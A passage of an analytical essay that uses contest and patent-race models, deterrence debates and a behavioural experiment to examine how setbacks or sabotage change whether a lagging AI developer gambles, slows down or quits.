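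The gain from a long shot peaks at a gap of about 1.4. A setback that moves a laggard from 0.5 behind to 2 behind makes the long shot more attractive, but one that leaves it 6 behind removes almost all of the gain. The laggard will also accept a method that is worse on average. In this example, doubling the spread is worthwhile as long as it lowers average progress by less than the gap, so a laggard that is 2 behind would give up almost 2 units of expected progress for it.

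A laggard can also rely on luck by working on something different from the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, models two firms with fixed budgets that each choose between two research paths. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so a laggard that copies the leader never closes the gap. Suppose the leader's path succeeds 50% of the time and the alternative 40%. A laggard on the alternative gains a step 20% of the time and loses one 30% of the time. Cabral shows that when the two paths are almost equally good and the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard is more likely to choose the worse one, which tends to widen the gap. If one path is much better, both firms take it. A developer that drops the leader's approach after an attack may therefore be acting sensibly, and the new approach could be safer or more dangerous than the old one.

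### Gambling up to the point of quitting

*Hail Mary Pass* combines the long shot with the option to leave. The title is an American football term for a desperate long throw late in a game. Two agents compete for one prize, and each can see how far apart they are. At every moment, each agent either quits for good or pays to stay, at a running cost that corresponds to *c* in the first calculation. An agent that stays chooses between a safe move, which adds progress at a steady rate of 1, and a risky move, which adds progress at an average rate of 1 + π but with random ups and downs. The leader has a constant chance of finishing and taking the whole prize, and the follower cannot finish until it takes the lead.

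In equilibrium, the follower quits once the gap reaches a certain size, *k*\*. At every smaller gap, it takes the risky move, however poor that move is on average. If it played safe instead, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change. The follower would then be paying to stay in a race it couldn't win, so it would do better to leave.

The leader's behaviour depends on how good the risky move is:

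- **Low return (π is zero or negative):** The leader always plays safe.
- **High return:** The risky move is a good investment in its own right, so both agents take it throughout.
- **Medium return:** The risky move is better than the safe one on average, but not by enough to tempt a leader with a small lead. The leader plays safe until its lead passes a second threshold, *k*\*\*, and gambles from there up to *k*\*.

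In the medium case, the leader gambles to push the follower out. Near *k*\*, a little good luck makes the follower quit, which guarantees the leader the prize, while bad luck still leaves the leader well ahead.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, give a sense of scale. Measure the gap in years of safe progress. Suppose that the leader finishes at a rate of 20% a year, agents discount the future by 5% a year, the prize is worth 50 years of running costs, and a year of the risky move has a standard deviation of one year's safe progress. Solving the model then gives:

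| Average yearly progress from the risky move | Gap at which the follower quits |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as the safe move) | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years |
| 0 | 1.8 years |

In the last row, a follower a year and a half behind switches from a method that reliably makes progress to one that on average makes none. With these numbers, the medium case covers average progress between 1 and about 1.25. When average progress is 1.1, the leader gambles only if the follower is within about 0.85 years of quitting.

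The follower in this model starts to gamble as soon as it is behind, and it has only one risky move, so falling further behind doesn't make it gamble harder. A setback therefore changes a developer's choice only if it turns a leader into a follower, which then gambles whenever the return is low or medium, or pushes a follower past *k*\*, where it quits. An attack can also change *k*\*. If it doubled the follower's running costs without changing the leader's, the follower in the first row would quit at a gap of 2.3 years instead of 3.3. A follower that was 2.5 years behind would then leave the race with its capability intact.

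The prize here is the difference between winning and losing, so it plays the same role as enmity. Making it a hundred times larger only about triples the gap at which the laggard quits, from 3.3 years to 9.8 in the first row. A state that cares enormously about winning would therefore still quit at some gap, though perhaps not one that any rival could open up.

The prediction that a laggard will quit depends more on the model's assumptions than the prediction that it will gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* also covers contests in which the follower has some chance of finishing while still behind, or in which the loser gets a smaller prize. If the follower's expected gains from these sources exceed its running costs, it never quits. With the numbers above, a rate of finishing while behind of just over 2% a year would be enough. The lagging firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in a similar position.

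*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models a race that nobody can leave. Players choose how much randomness to add but can't change the average, and patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. A laggard that is very far behind therefore still gambles in this model, whereas in *Hail Mary Pass* it has quit. Which prediction to use depends on whether quitting would save the laggard anything it cares about. A leader with a large lead plays safe in Cabral and Anderson's model but may gamble in *Hail Mary Pass* to finish off its rival. Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant.

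### Discouragement

If the risky move in *Hail Mary Pass* becomes useless, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, explain why such a small lead can be decisive. In their simplest model, two firms gain experience at the same speed, and experience improves their chance of making the discovery. If both stayed to the end, both would expect to lose money. The leader is the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. The follower knows it would have to quit then, so it quits at once to save the expense, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

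A follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. It might complete a preliminary stage first by luck or catch up before the leader notices. To study the second possibility, Fudenberg and colleagues let firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can stop, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind quits. Near the end of the race, a follower one step behind chooses at random between quitting and advancing two steps.

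For example, suppose the patent is worth 20, a fast period costs 3, a slow one costs 1, and the leader has three steps left. In equilibrium, a follower one step behind quits 89% of the time and otherwise goes at full speed. If a setback then puts it two steps behind, it always quits. The effect of a setback that takes it from level to one step behind is less predictable, because the same developer in that position could either quit or go at full speed.

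Other models have a gentler version of this discouragement. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the follower makes less effort than the leader, and that both make less effort as the gap widens. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also find that the leader works harder and that both speed up if the follower catches up. In Ryvkin's (2022) model of a contest with a deadline, in *To Fight or to Give Up?*, effort is high while the players are level and collapses soon after one takes the lead. In all three models, a setback to the laggard would slow the race down.

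In a race without a finish line, a setback could instead lead a laggard to spend more. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) models firms that compete indefinitely to innovate. They invest when they are far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, but also when they are behind, both to regain the lead and to stop their rival from pulling further ahead. This model seems to fit companies that sell successive AI models to the same customers, while the discouragement models seem to fit a race to a single decisive system. A developer that doesn't know which kind of race it is in could reasonably spend either more or less after a setback.

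A laggard can also make less effort while taking more risk. In the two-stage race of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. An observer who sees a developer cut its budget after a setback might therefore think it is giving up, even if it has moved its remaining money to a long shot.

### What the laggard knows and how long it has left

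Discouragement requires a laggard to know, or at least suspect, that it is behind. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), study a project with two stages, where nobody knows at the outset whether the first stage is possible. Once one competitor completes it, the doubt is gone for anyone who hears the news. The leader then carries on if the prize is at least *c*/μ, where *c* is the yearly cost of working and μ is the yearly rate of completing the second stage. The laggard needs a larger prize:

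prize ≥ (*c*/μ) × (1 + (2μ + *r*)/λ),

where λ is its rate of completing the first stage and *r* is the discount rate. Suppose μ is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05. The leader carries on for a prize worth 10 years of costs, but the laggard needs 22.5. If an attack halves the laggard's speed in the first stage, it needs 35. With a prize worth 30, the attack would make it quit although it was still only one stage behind.

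News of the leader's success lowers a laggard's chance of winning but also proves that the goal is possible. Bimpikis and colleagues call these the competition effect and the encouragement effect. A lack of news is also discouraging if the laggard would have heard of a success. Suppose a developer starts out 50% confident that the first stage is possible and has got nowhere after five years of steady work. With the rates above, its confidence falls to 12% if it can see that its rival has got nowhere either, but only to 24% if it can't see its rival's intermediate results. In the contests that Bimpikis and colleagues compare, competitors without any progress keep trying for longer when nobody announces intermediate results.

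A developer whose training runs keep failing because of hidden sabotage may decide that its approach doesn't work and give up on it. If it then discovers the sabotage, it no longer has that reason to quit. An attacker that wanted its victim to give up would therefore do better to stay hidden, because revealing the attack could bring the victim back into the race.

A deadline gives a laggard another reason to stop. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Chasing Contests*, model a leader that needs one more breakthrough and a chaser that needs two. The chaser works from the start but gives up if it hasn't made its first breakthrough by a certain time, because it no longer has much hope of making both. Once it has one, it works until the end. Provided the leader isn't too prone to procrastinate, the chaser's stopping point comes this long before the deadline:

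(1/2λ) × ln(1/(1 − 2φ)), with φ = *c*/(λ*v* − *c*),

where λ is now the rate of breakthroughs, *c* the running cost and *v* the prize. If breakthroughs come once a year on average and λ*v* is five times the cost, the chaser stops about four months before the deadline. If λ*v* is only 3.5 times the cost, it stops almost ten months before.

The effect of an attack can therefore depend on its timing. Suppose sabotage destroys the chaser's only breakthrough six months before the deadline. In the first case, the chaser starts again from nothing, and in the second it quits. If the sabotage came two months before the deadline, the chaser would quit in both cases. AI races have no official deadline, but an election, the end of a funding round or a firm belief about when the leader will finish could have much the same effect.

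Chen and Liu also find that the chaser never stops earlier when its progress is hidden from the leader, and sometimes stops later. If the leader learned of the chaser's first breakthrough, it would start working sooner, which would make the breakthrough less valuable to the chaser. This result depends on their assumption that the leader puts off effort until it feels threatened, which may fit a complacent incumbent but hardly fits an AI company already working as fast as it can.

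### When the long shot can harm everyone

The deadline race from the start of this section can also include the risk of a disaster that harms the gambler along with everyone else. In this version, the payoffs are the same as before (0 for winning, −*e* for losing to the leader and −1 for disaster), and staying in reduces the laggard's payoff by 0.01. The uncertain method doubles the spread and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, whether or not the laggard would have won. The table gives the gaps at which the laggard gambles. It waits at smaller gaps and quits at larger ones.

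| Enmity (*e*) | Gambling zone with no danger | Gambling zone with a 5% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4.1 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 4.5 | 0.2 to 3.9 |
| 1 | 0 to 4.7 | 0.1 to 4.6 |

At low enmity, the range of gaps over which the laggard gambles shrinks from both ends. A laggard that is slightly behind has a good chance without the gamble, and one that is far behind would risk a disaster for very little. At an enmity of 0.2 the range vanishes, so the laggard waits until the gap reaches about 1.6 and then quits. A laggard that finds defeat as bad as disaster behaves almost as it would in a patent race, so the contest models are most reliable for the most hostile laggards.

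As in the first calculation, the danger deters a laggard much less if only the first system finished can cause a disaster. At *e* = 0.3, the zone would then run from 0.4 to 3.5.

The risk of a disaster should restrain the leader more than the laggard. If a disaster happens, a leader that is almost certain to win loses 1, while a laggard that is almost certain to lose gives up only 1 − *e*. In *Hail Mary Pass*, it makes sense for the leader to gamble on pushing its rival out when the risky move has a medium return, but that gamble is therefore hard to justify if the move could harm everyone.

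### What quitting means for a state

In these models, a competitor that quits stops investing, gets nothing and never comes back. A company that runs out of money can come close to this. A state that gives up on being first still has other choices, and these affect whether it quits and how much the leader gains if it does.

The laggard could stop its most advanced work. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm that stops can't return, and remark that its position could only get worse while it was out. That is less true of AI, because methods spread and a state that resumes after two years can start from what others have learned. A laggard therefore gives up less by quitting and might do it earlier than these models predict, but the leader couldn't count on it to stay out.

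The laggard could get access to the leader's systems, which would make losing less painful. Grossman and Shapiro consider a version of this in which the leader licenses its results to the follower. Whether access leads the laggard to quit depends on the terms. After the moderate setback in the first calculation, the laggard with an enmity of 0.8 gambled, and the gamble was worth about −0.55 to it. If it could get access only by quitting, and access reduced its loss from the leader's victory to less than 0.55, it would quit. If the leader promised access whatever the laggard did, losing after a gamble would be less painful too, and the laggard would still gamble when access reduced that loss to 0.55. An offer meant to end a rival's programme therefore has to be conditional on the programme ending, which requires some way to check that it has.

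A state that steals the leader's finished system is still competing, even if it closes its own expensive projects. It also spends less than before, so a setback that raises the cost of its own research may push it towards theft. The state may understand the stolen system less well than the developer that built it. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, it would be deploying at the limit of its knowledge, where the risk of disaster is highest.

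Finally, a state could follow the leader's published work, keeping enough researchers and computing power to reproduce it. This costs far less than racing and preserves the skills needed to rejoin the race if the leader has a setback, but it works only while the leader publishes. If the leader responded to the race by keeping its methods secret, the laggard would lose its cheapest alternative to racing and would again have to choose between a long shot and giving up.

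## How the leader's response and the prospect of further attacks change the choice

A laggard's prospects after a setback depend partly on how the leader uses its longer lead. If the leader slows down to work on safety, the laggard gains time and has less to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this slowdown when capabilities are public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms compete for profit indefinitely, a longer lead can have the opposite effect.

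### When a longer lead ends the leader's restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) is zero unless the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. The threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1. A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a smaller proportion β for each unit its rival adds.

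In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level on the threshold both advance at speed *g*, which carries no risk. If one falls behind, it goes at full speed until it is level again, and the leader decides when, if ever, to slow down so the other firm can catch up.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that hazard.

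| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The cutoffs come from what a firm gains by going at full speed instead of speed *g*. If both firms speed up, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one does, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will never do the same.

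A laggard's setback widens the gap without moving the frontier, so the frontier stays the same distance from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under pacing, widening the gap in this way can turn a pausing leader into a racing one, but never the reverse. A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead in return for a safe future in which both firms pace. The further behind the laggard is, the more lead the leader gives up and the longer it waits for that future.

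To illustrate, let α be 2, β 1, *g* 0.5 and the discount rate 3, with a constant hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader is exactly on the threshold. The paper's formulas then give these values, as multiples of the leader's current profit:

| Gap | Pacing until the laggard catches up | Racing forever | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pace |
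| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Race |

The leader switches from running no risk to racing when the gap reaches about 0.29. If sabotage pushes the laggard from 0.1 behind to 0.5 behind, the leader therefore starts a race that eventually ends in disaster, even though the laggard behaves exactly as it did before.

The attack also raises the leader's expected profit by 39%, because its rival is weaker and the leader discounts the future so steeply that the eventual disaster reduces that profit only slightly. The victim loses about two-thirds of its expected profit. A leader that cared about the disaster for reasons other than profit would gain less from attacking.

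This danger disappears if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because a leader on the threshold then paces no matter how wide the gap is. If the firms were already racing, a setback changes neither firm's speed. If they were level and pacing, the victim goes from speed *g* to full speed. This adds no danger until the victim catches up, though it would look alarming.

In the model, an attack has a better result if it hits the front-runner and leaves it ahead. Such an attack lowers the frontier and narrows the gap, and both changes help when the firms follow the pacing pattern. The model doesn't include retaliation, which could easily outweigh these benefits.

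Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the gap because a lead in their model is useful only for winning, so a leader with more than it needs can give up the surplus to be safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, any increase in the lead earns the leader more money. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption suits a race to build one decisive system, while Fudenberg and Koh's suits companies selling competing AI models.

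### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

The leader can respond only to what it sees. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how much secrecy a mutual slowdown can survive depends on how long a firm's internal systems stay hidden from its rival before the firm deploys them.

With the numbers above, pacing survives only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough to build a hidden lead of 0.30. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives at any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

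In the middle range, each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with pacing, and races forever otherwise. The model doesn't include sabotage, but a firm stalled by an attack would also deviate from the agreed path. Taken literally, the rule would then end the slowdown even though nobody had cheated. Developers who wanted a slowdown to survive accidents and attacks by outsiders would need to agree in advance on how a damaged firm could catch up.

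### When disaster deters the laggard

Tan's model has no gap, since the two players are identical. But one extension lets a player believe that its own system is safer or less safe than its rival's, and this makes it possible to ask what a setback would do. If the loser gets nothing, deploying first is better than letting the rival deploy when

π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂) > 0,

where *V* is the value of a working system, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the loss from a disaster, and π₁ and π₂ the chances that the player's own system and its rival's are safe. Tan uses the last term to explain why a player that thinks itself more careful than its rival is keener to deploy. For a laggard with a rushed system, the term is negative.

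Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and both systems have a 50% chance of being safe. Each player deploys once *V* passes 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 120. If a setback leaves the laggard with a system that has a 30% chance of being safe, it deploys only if *V* is above 100, or above 700 if *D* is 1,000. The size of the disaster cancels out when the players are identical, but after the setback it again deters the laggard.

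The deterrent fails if the laggard thinks the leader is even more reckless. If the laggard gave the leader's system a 10% chance of being safe, it would deploy at any value of *V*. An attack that convinced the laggard that the leader was reckless could therefore lead it to deploy, even if its own system were no better than before.

Tan also argues, without deriving it from the model, that good monitoring has different effects early and late in a race. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is far from deploying will turn to safety. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may release an unsafe system in self-defence. On this view, a setback is much less dangerous early in the race than near the end.

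### Pausing from behind

The essay *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that a laggard that would lose anyway should stop openly, because a leader under less pressure may take the time to make its system safer. In a patent race, by contrast, a competitor drops out to save money.

The argument assumes that the laggard can't catch up, that the leader won't slow down enough on its own for the laggard to pass it, that the laggard prefers defeat to an AI takeover, and that coming second isn't worth competing for. The leader must also be able to see whether the laggard has resumed, and must be sure of staying ahead if both resume, even after a technical surprise. The laggard doesn't have to be confident that the leader will respond because, according to the essay, any chance of a response lowers the risk.

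These conditions are strict, but a laggard with a small chance of winning can weigh that chance against the benefit of pausing. Suppose the leader's system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and there is a 50% chance that the leader would respond to a pause by cutting this risk to 10%. With the usual payoffs and no running costs, pausing beats carrying on carefully if the laggard's chance of winning is below about 8% at an enmity of 0.5, or 2% at an enmity of 0.8. A severe setback could bring a laggard below these limits, but a moderate one probably wouldn't.

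In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard that slows down makes the leader less willing to let it catch up, so the laggard does better to keep racing. In Gan's model of three equal companies, when one slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. A rule binding all three would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, while one company slowing down by itself reduces it much less. But these companies start level, so none is in the hopeless position the essay describes.

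The essay's author mostly abandoned the argument in May 2026 because AI progress might not be smooth enough for it to work and a short pause seemed far too little to make the systems safe. The second objection matters less to the laggard's choice than to how much that choice helps everyone else. If the laggard really has nothing to lose, even a small reduction in risk is worth having.

### Giving up one technology for others

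A laggard is more likely to stop if it gets something in return. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can agree to share ordinary AI discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race for a decisive breakthrough. Without an agreement, the laggard's choice depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, which the paper calls the Hopeless Laggard effect. If they are worth more, it may continue even with no hope of the breakthrough. In one of the paper's examples, each period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including the expected harm from accidents, but brings a 40% chance of a discovery, for an expected benefit of about 3.4. Falling further behind doesn't change these figures, but an attack that cut the chance of a discovery to a third of its former level would reduce the expected benefit to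 about 1.1, and research would no longer be worthwhile.

In the same example, the size of the gap determines whether the two can agree:

| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Laggard accepts? | Leader accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

A laggard one discovery behind thinks it can still win, and a leader three discoveries ahead sees too little threat to make an agreement worthwhile. The paper calls this the Goldilocks effect. Sabotage that moved the laggard from one discovery behind to two would make an agreement possible, but a slightly stronger attack would rule it out, and both sides would keep racing.

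The agreement also needs high stakes. If losing the breakthrough lowered a developer's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap and the leader would never offer. But an attack that made the victim more afraid of losing would lead the victim to demand more in return for accepting, without giving the leader more reason to offer it.

Stafford and Trager find some support in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft mainly banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade demanded access to civilian nuclear technology, and the final text of 1968 guaranteed it. Being close to a weapon seems to have given them bargaining power that they would have lost if their programmes had been sabotaged.

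### Sabotage as a repeated choice

The players in these models cannot damage each other. A simple contest, which is not a published result, illustrates how that option affects effort. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined effective effort. Damage makes each unit of the victim's effort less effective.

| Victim's productivity relative to its rival's | Effort by each side | Victim's chance of winning | Victim's net gain | Rival's net gain |
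|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

When an attack sets back a laggard, the laggard makes less effort because effort now achieves less, and the leader eases off because it has less to fear. The race therefore slows. An attack that brought a leader back level with its rival would speed the race up.

A little extra enmity is enough to cancel the discouragement. If an attack halves the productivity of a developer that was level with its rival, the victim works as hard as before once the prize is worth 9% more to it, which would mean an increase in *e* from 0.8 to about 0.87. For a developer that falls from half its rival's productivity to a fifth, the prize would have to be worth a third more.

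In this contest, halving the rival's productivity is worth 0.19 to either side if the rival holds back and 0.14 if the rival attacks too. If the attacker's own losses from an attack are below 0.14, both sides attack. They end up level again, each worse off by those losses. RAND's one-shot game between the United States and China has the same outcome.

The prospect of later rounds can restrain both sides if enough rounds are likely to follow. Suppose the contest repeats and one attack would start endless mutual sabotage. If an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.05, both sides hold back when each round has at least a 74% chance of being followed by another. If it lowers the payoff by only 0.01, the chance has to be at least 95%, because endless mutual sabotage is then a weaker punishment. Cyberattacks may therefore be harder to deter this way than missile strikes. The deterrent is also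 weaker when a race is about to produce a decisive winner, because few rounds are left.

### Expecting another strike

A developer that expects another attack has a further reason to hurry. In the first calculation, the developer narrowly preferred its patient plan before any setback. If the leader has a steady 5% chance of finishing each month, the patient plan takes about 15 months and the hasty one about 10, so the patient plan leaves the developer exposed to attack for about five months longer.

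Suppose that a strike would end the project and could come at any time. At an enmity of 0.8, the developer switches to the hasty plan if it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 4% a year. At an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is about 40% a year. The 4% threshold is low because the two plans were almost equally good to begin with. Even so, the developer switches without suffering any damage, so a failed attack could be enough to change its plan by convincing it that another was coming.

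The timing of the expected strike matters as much as its likelihood. If the attacker always waits until a project is nearly finished, the patient and hasty plans are equally exposed. The threat then makes both plans less valuable without changing which is better, and a strong enough threat makes the developer leave the race. After the moderate setback, when the developer prefers to gamble, it would leave only if the attacker had about a 96% chance of stopping it.

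A threat works much better if it applies only to the hasty plan. If the attacker would leave a careful project alone, a 54% chance of stopping a reckless one is enough to make the same developer wait. An attacker that wants a safer race should therefore make it as clear as possible that it won't attack a careful project. The victim also has to believe this, which will be difficult if it was being careful when it was first attacked.

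The attack may also raise enmity. In the example, if *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a yearly strike chance of about 25%, rather than 40%, is enough to push the developer into haste. The two effects reinforce each other. An attack by a third party, or one that came with a credible offer of mutual restraint, need not raise enmity towards the leader.

### Whether threatened states back down

Supporters of deterrence expect the threat of sabotage to make states more careful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the MAIM proposal against several critics. One objection, from Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, is that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

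Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that carries on. The state has to spend heavily on defences, which leaves less for research. Escalating attacks also show it that its rivals are serious. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all AI systems that do AI research without human involvement, so that the state has a reason to choose safer ones. They don't believe that a state expecting such a response would try for dominance regardless of the consequences.

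Their best argument is the one about risky methods, because it makes the threat conditional. The argument about defences is weaker for a laggard, because anything that slows all of its remaining work favours the hasty plan, just as a loss of speed does. The slowdown from added protection could therefore lead a hostile laggard to choose that plan.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could draw the necessary line. AI progress is gradual, outsiders may misjudge a project, and an attack might not stop it. They say a threatened state could respond by strengthening its defences, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. Its leaders might also find it politically impossible to give in to what their opponents would call blackmail. But Wildeford and Delaney think fear of war could also push a government towards a settlement, and they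 don't claim to know which response would prevail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. That uncertainty may be enough to discourage an extreme act. It is less helpful when a developer is choosing between a patient plan and a hasty one, because the developer has to know that the patient plan is safe from attack. If the threshold is vague, both plans seem to risk an attack, and the hasty one becomes more attractive.

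If threatened developers also hide their work, mutual restraint is harder to sustain. Deterrence therefore seems to depend on states accepting inspections or other monitoring before the first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend such monitoring.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) to leave it nearly powerless. ASI is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, but even someone who takes deterrence seriously does not assume that a threatened state will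 yield.

These figures are for a leader attacked by a laggard, and they would probably be too high for a laggard attacked by a leader. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China accepted limits too, in which case neither would dominate the other. A laggard that stops while the leader continues loses the race, so it would have a similar reason to back down only if the leader also accepted limits or offered it a share of the benefits.

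A laggard also has fewer resources for defence, so it may have to yield. But a state that lags in AI can still be strong in other ways. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

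## Checking the predictions against behaviour

The models assume that a laggard will gamble, wait or leave, depending on which benefits it most. People often don't choose this way, so the predictions need to be checked against how competitors have behaved when behind. The most direct test is an experiment framed as an AI race. Weightlifting contests and laboratory patent races are less closely related to AI, but they show more clearly how risk-taking and effort change with a competitor's position.

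### An experiment framed as an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's progress and previous choice. Unsafe also paid 1.4 tokens more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2.

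The danger came after the finish. The winner could lose everything it had earned in the race, with a probability equal to the share of its choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. (The paper calls this loss a "setback", but it has nothing to do with falling behind.)

The loser ran no such risk, so leaders and laggards had very different incentives. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a 90% maximum risk, each Unsafe choice by a player certain to win adds 10 percentage points to its chance of losing about 110 tokens. That is an expected loss of 11 tokens for a gain of 1.4. A player certain to lose gains the 1.4 tokens without any added risk, so someone hopelessly behind should choose Unsafe even with no thought of catching up. When the maximum is 10%, a certain winner's expected loss is only about 1.2 tokens, so the leader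 also gains slightly on average by choosing Unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, chose it 64% of the time. But 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in behaviour was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and the players' previous moves.

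The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the log-odds of choosing Unsafe. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered the log-odds by 0.296. A player with a 58% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore have about a 65% chance when one step behind. The p-value is 0.048, so if position made no difference, an effect at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the estimated reduction shrinks to 0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

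The effect of position also depends on what the players have just done. The regression has interaction terms, which let the effect differ between situations, and adding them up gives:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the log-odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

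Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to repeat it when they were ahead than when they were behind. The interaction between being ahead and the player's own previous Unsafe move is +0.466 (p = 0.011), which is large enough to reverse the sign of the effect of being ahead. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so this was the more common case. In regressions without interactions, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play (+0.065 or +0.106 per step), though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The title's claim therefore holds only for players who had just played safe, and the evidence is weak even for them.

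However, these figures may understate the effect of falling behind. A player who likes Unsafe for any reason will choose it often and get ahead as a result, so the data will show leaders choosing Unsafe even if being ahead makes nobody reckless. Adding the first-round choice to the regression should remove part of this bias, and it moves the estimates in the expected direction. Putting some players behind at random would remove much more of the bias and come closer to testing sabotage.

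### The rival's last move

The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than position did. In the regressions without interactions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. In the full regression, the effect of the rival's Unsafe move on a player who had chosen Safe was +0.607 (p = 0.002), about as large as the effect of being two steps behind. Yet an Unsafe move against a Safe one opens a gap of only half a step, so players seem to have responded much more to the move itself than to the resulting change in position.

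A different regression, preregistered to test attitudes to risk, gives weaker results for both position (−0.286, p = 0.064) and the rival's move (+0.282, p = 0.057). But other work supports the idea that people become more reckless when they see others being reckless. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found that the winner's choice in one round of a tournament strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next.

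Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts that a laggard takes more care when the leader does, because losing to a careful leader is less harmful. That can't be the reason here, since a rival's Unsafe choices harmed the loser only by slightly lowering its payment. Imitation or retaliation seems more likely. If developers behave the same way, a leader that attacked a laggard and then visibly slowed down to work on safety might provoke less recklessness than one that attacked and sped up.

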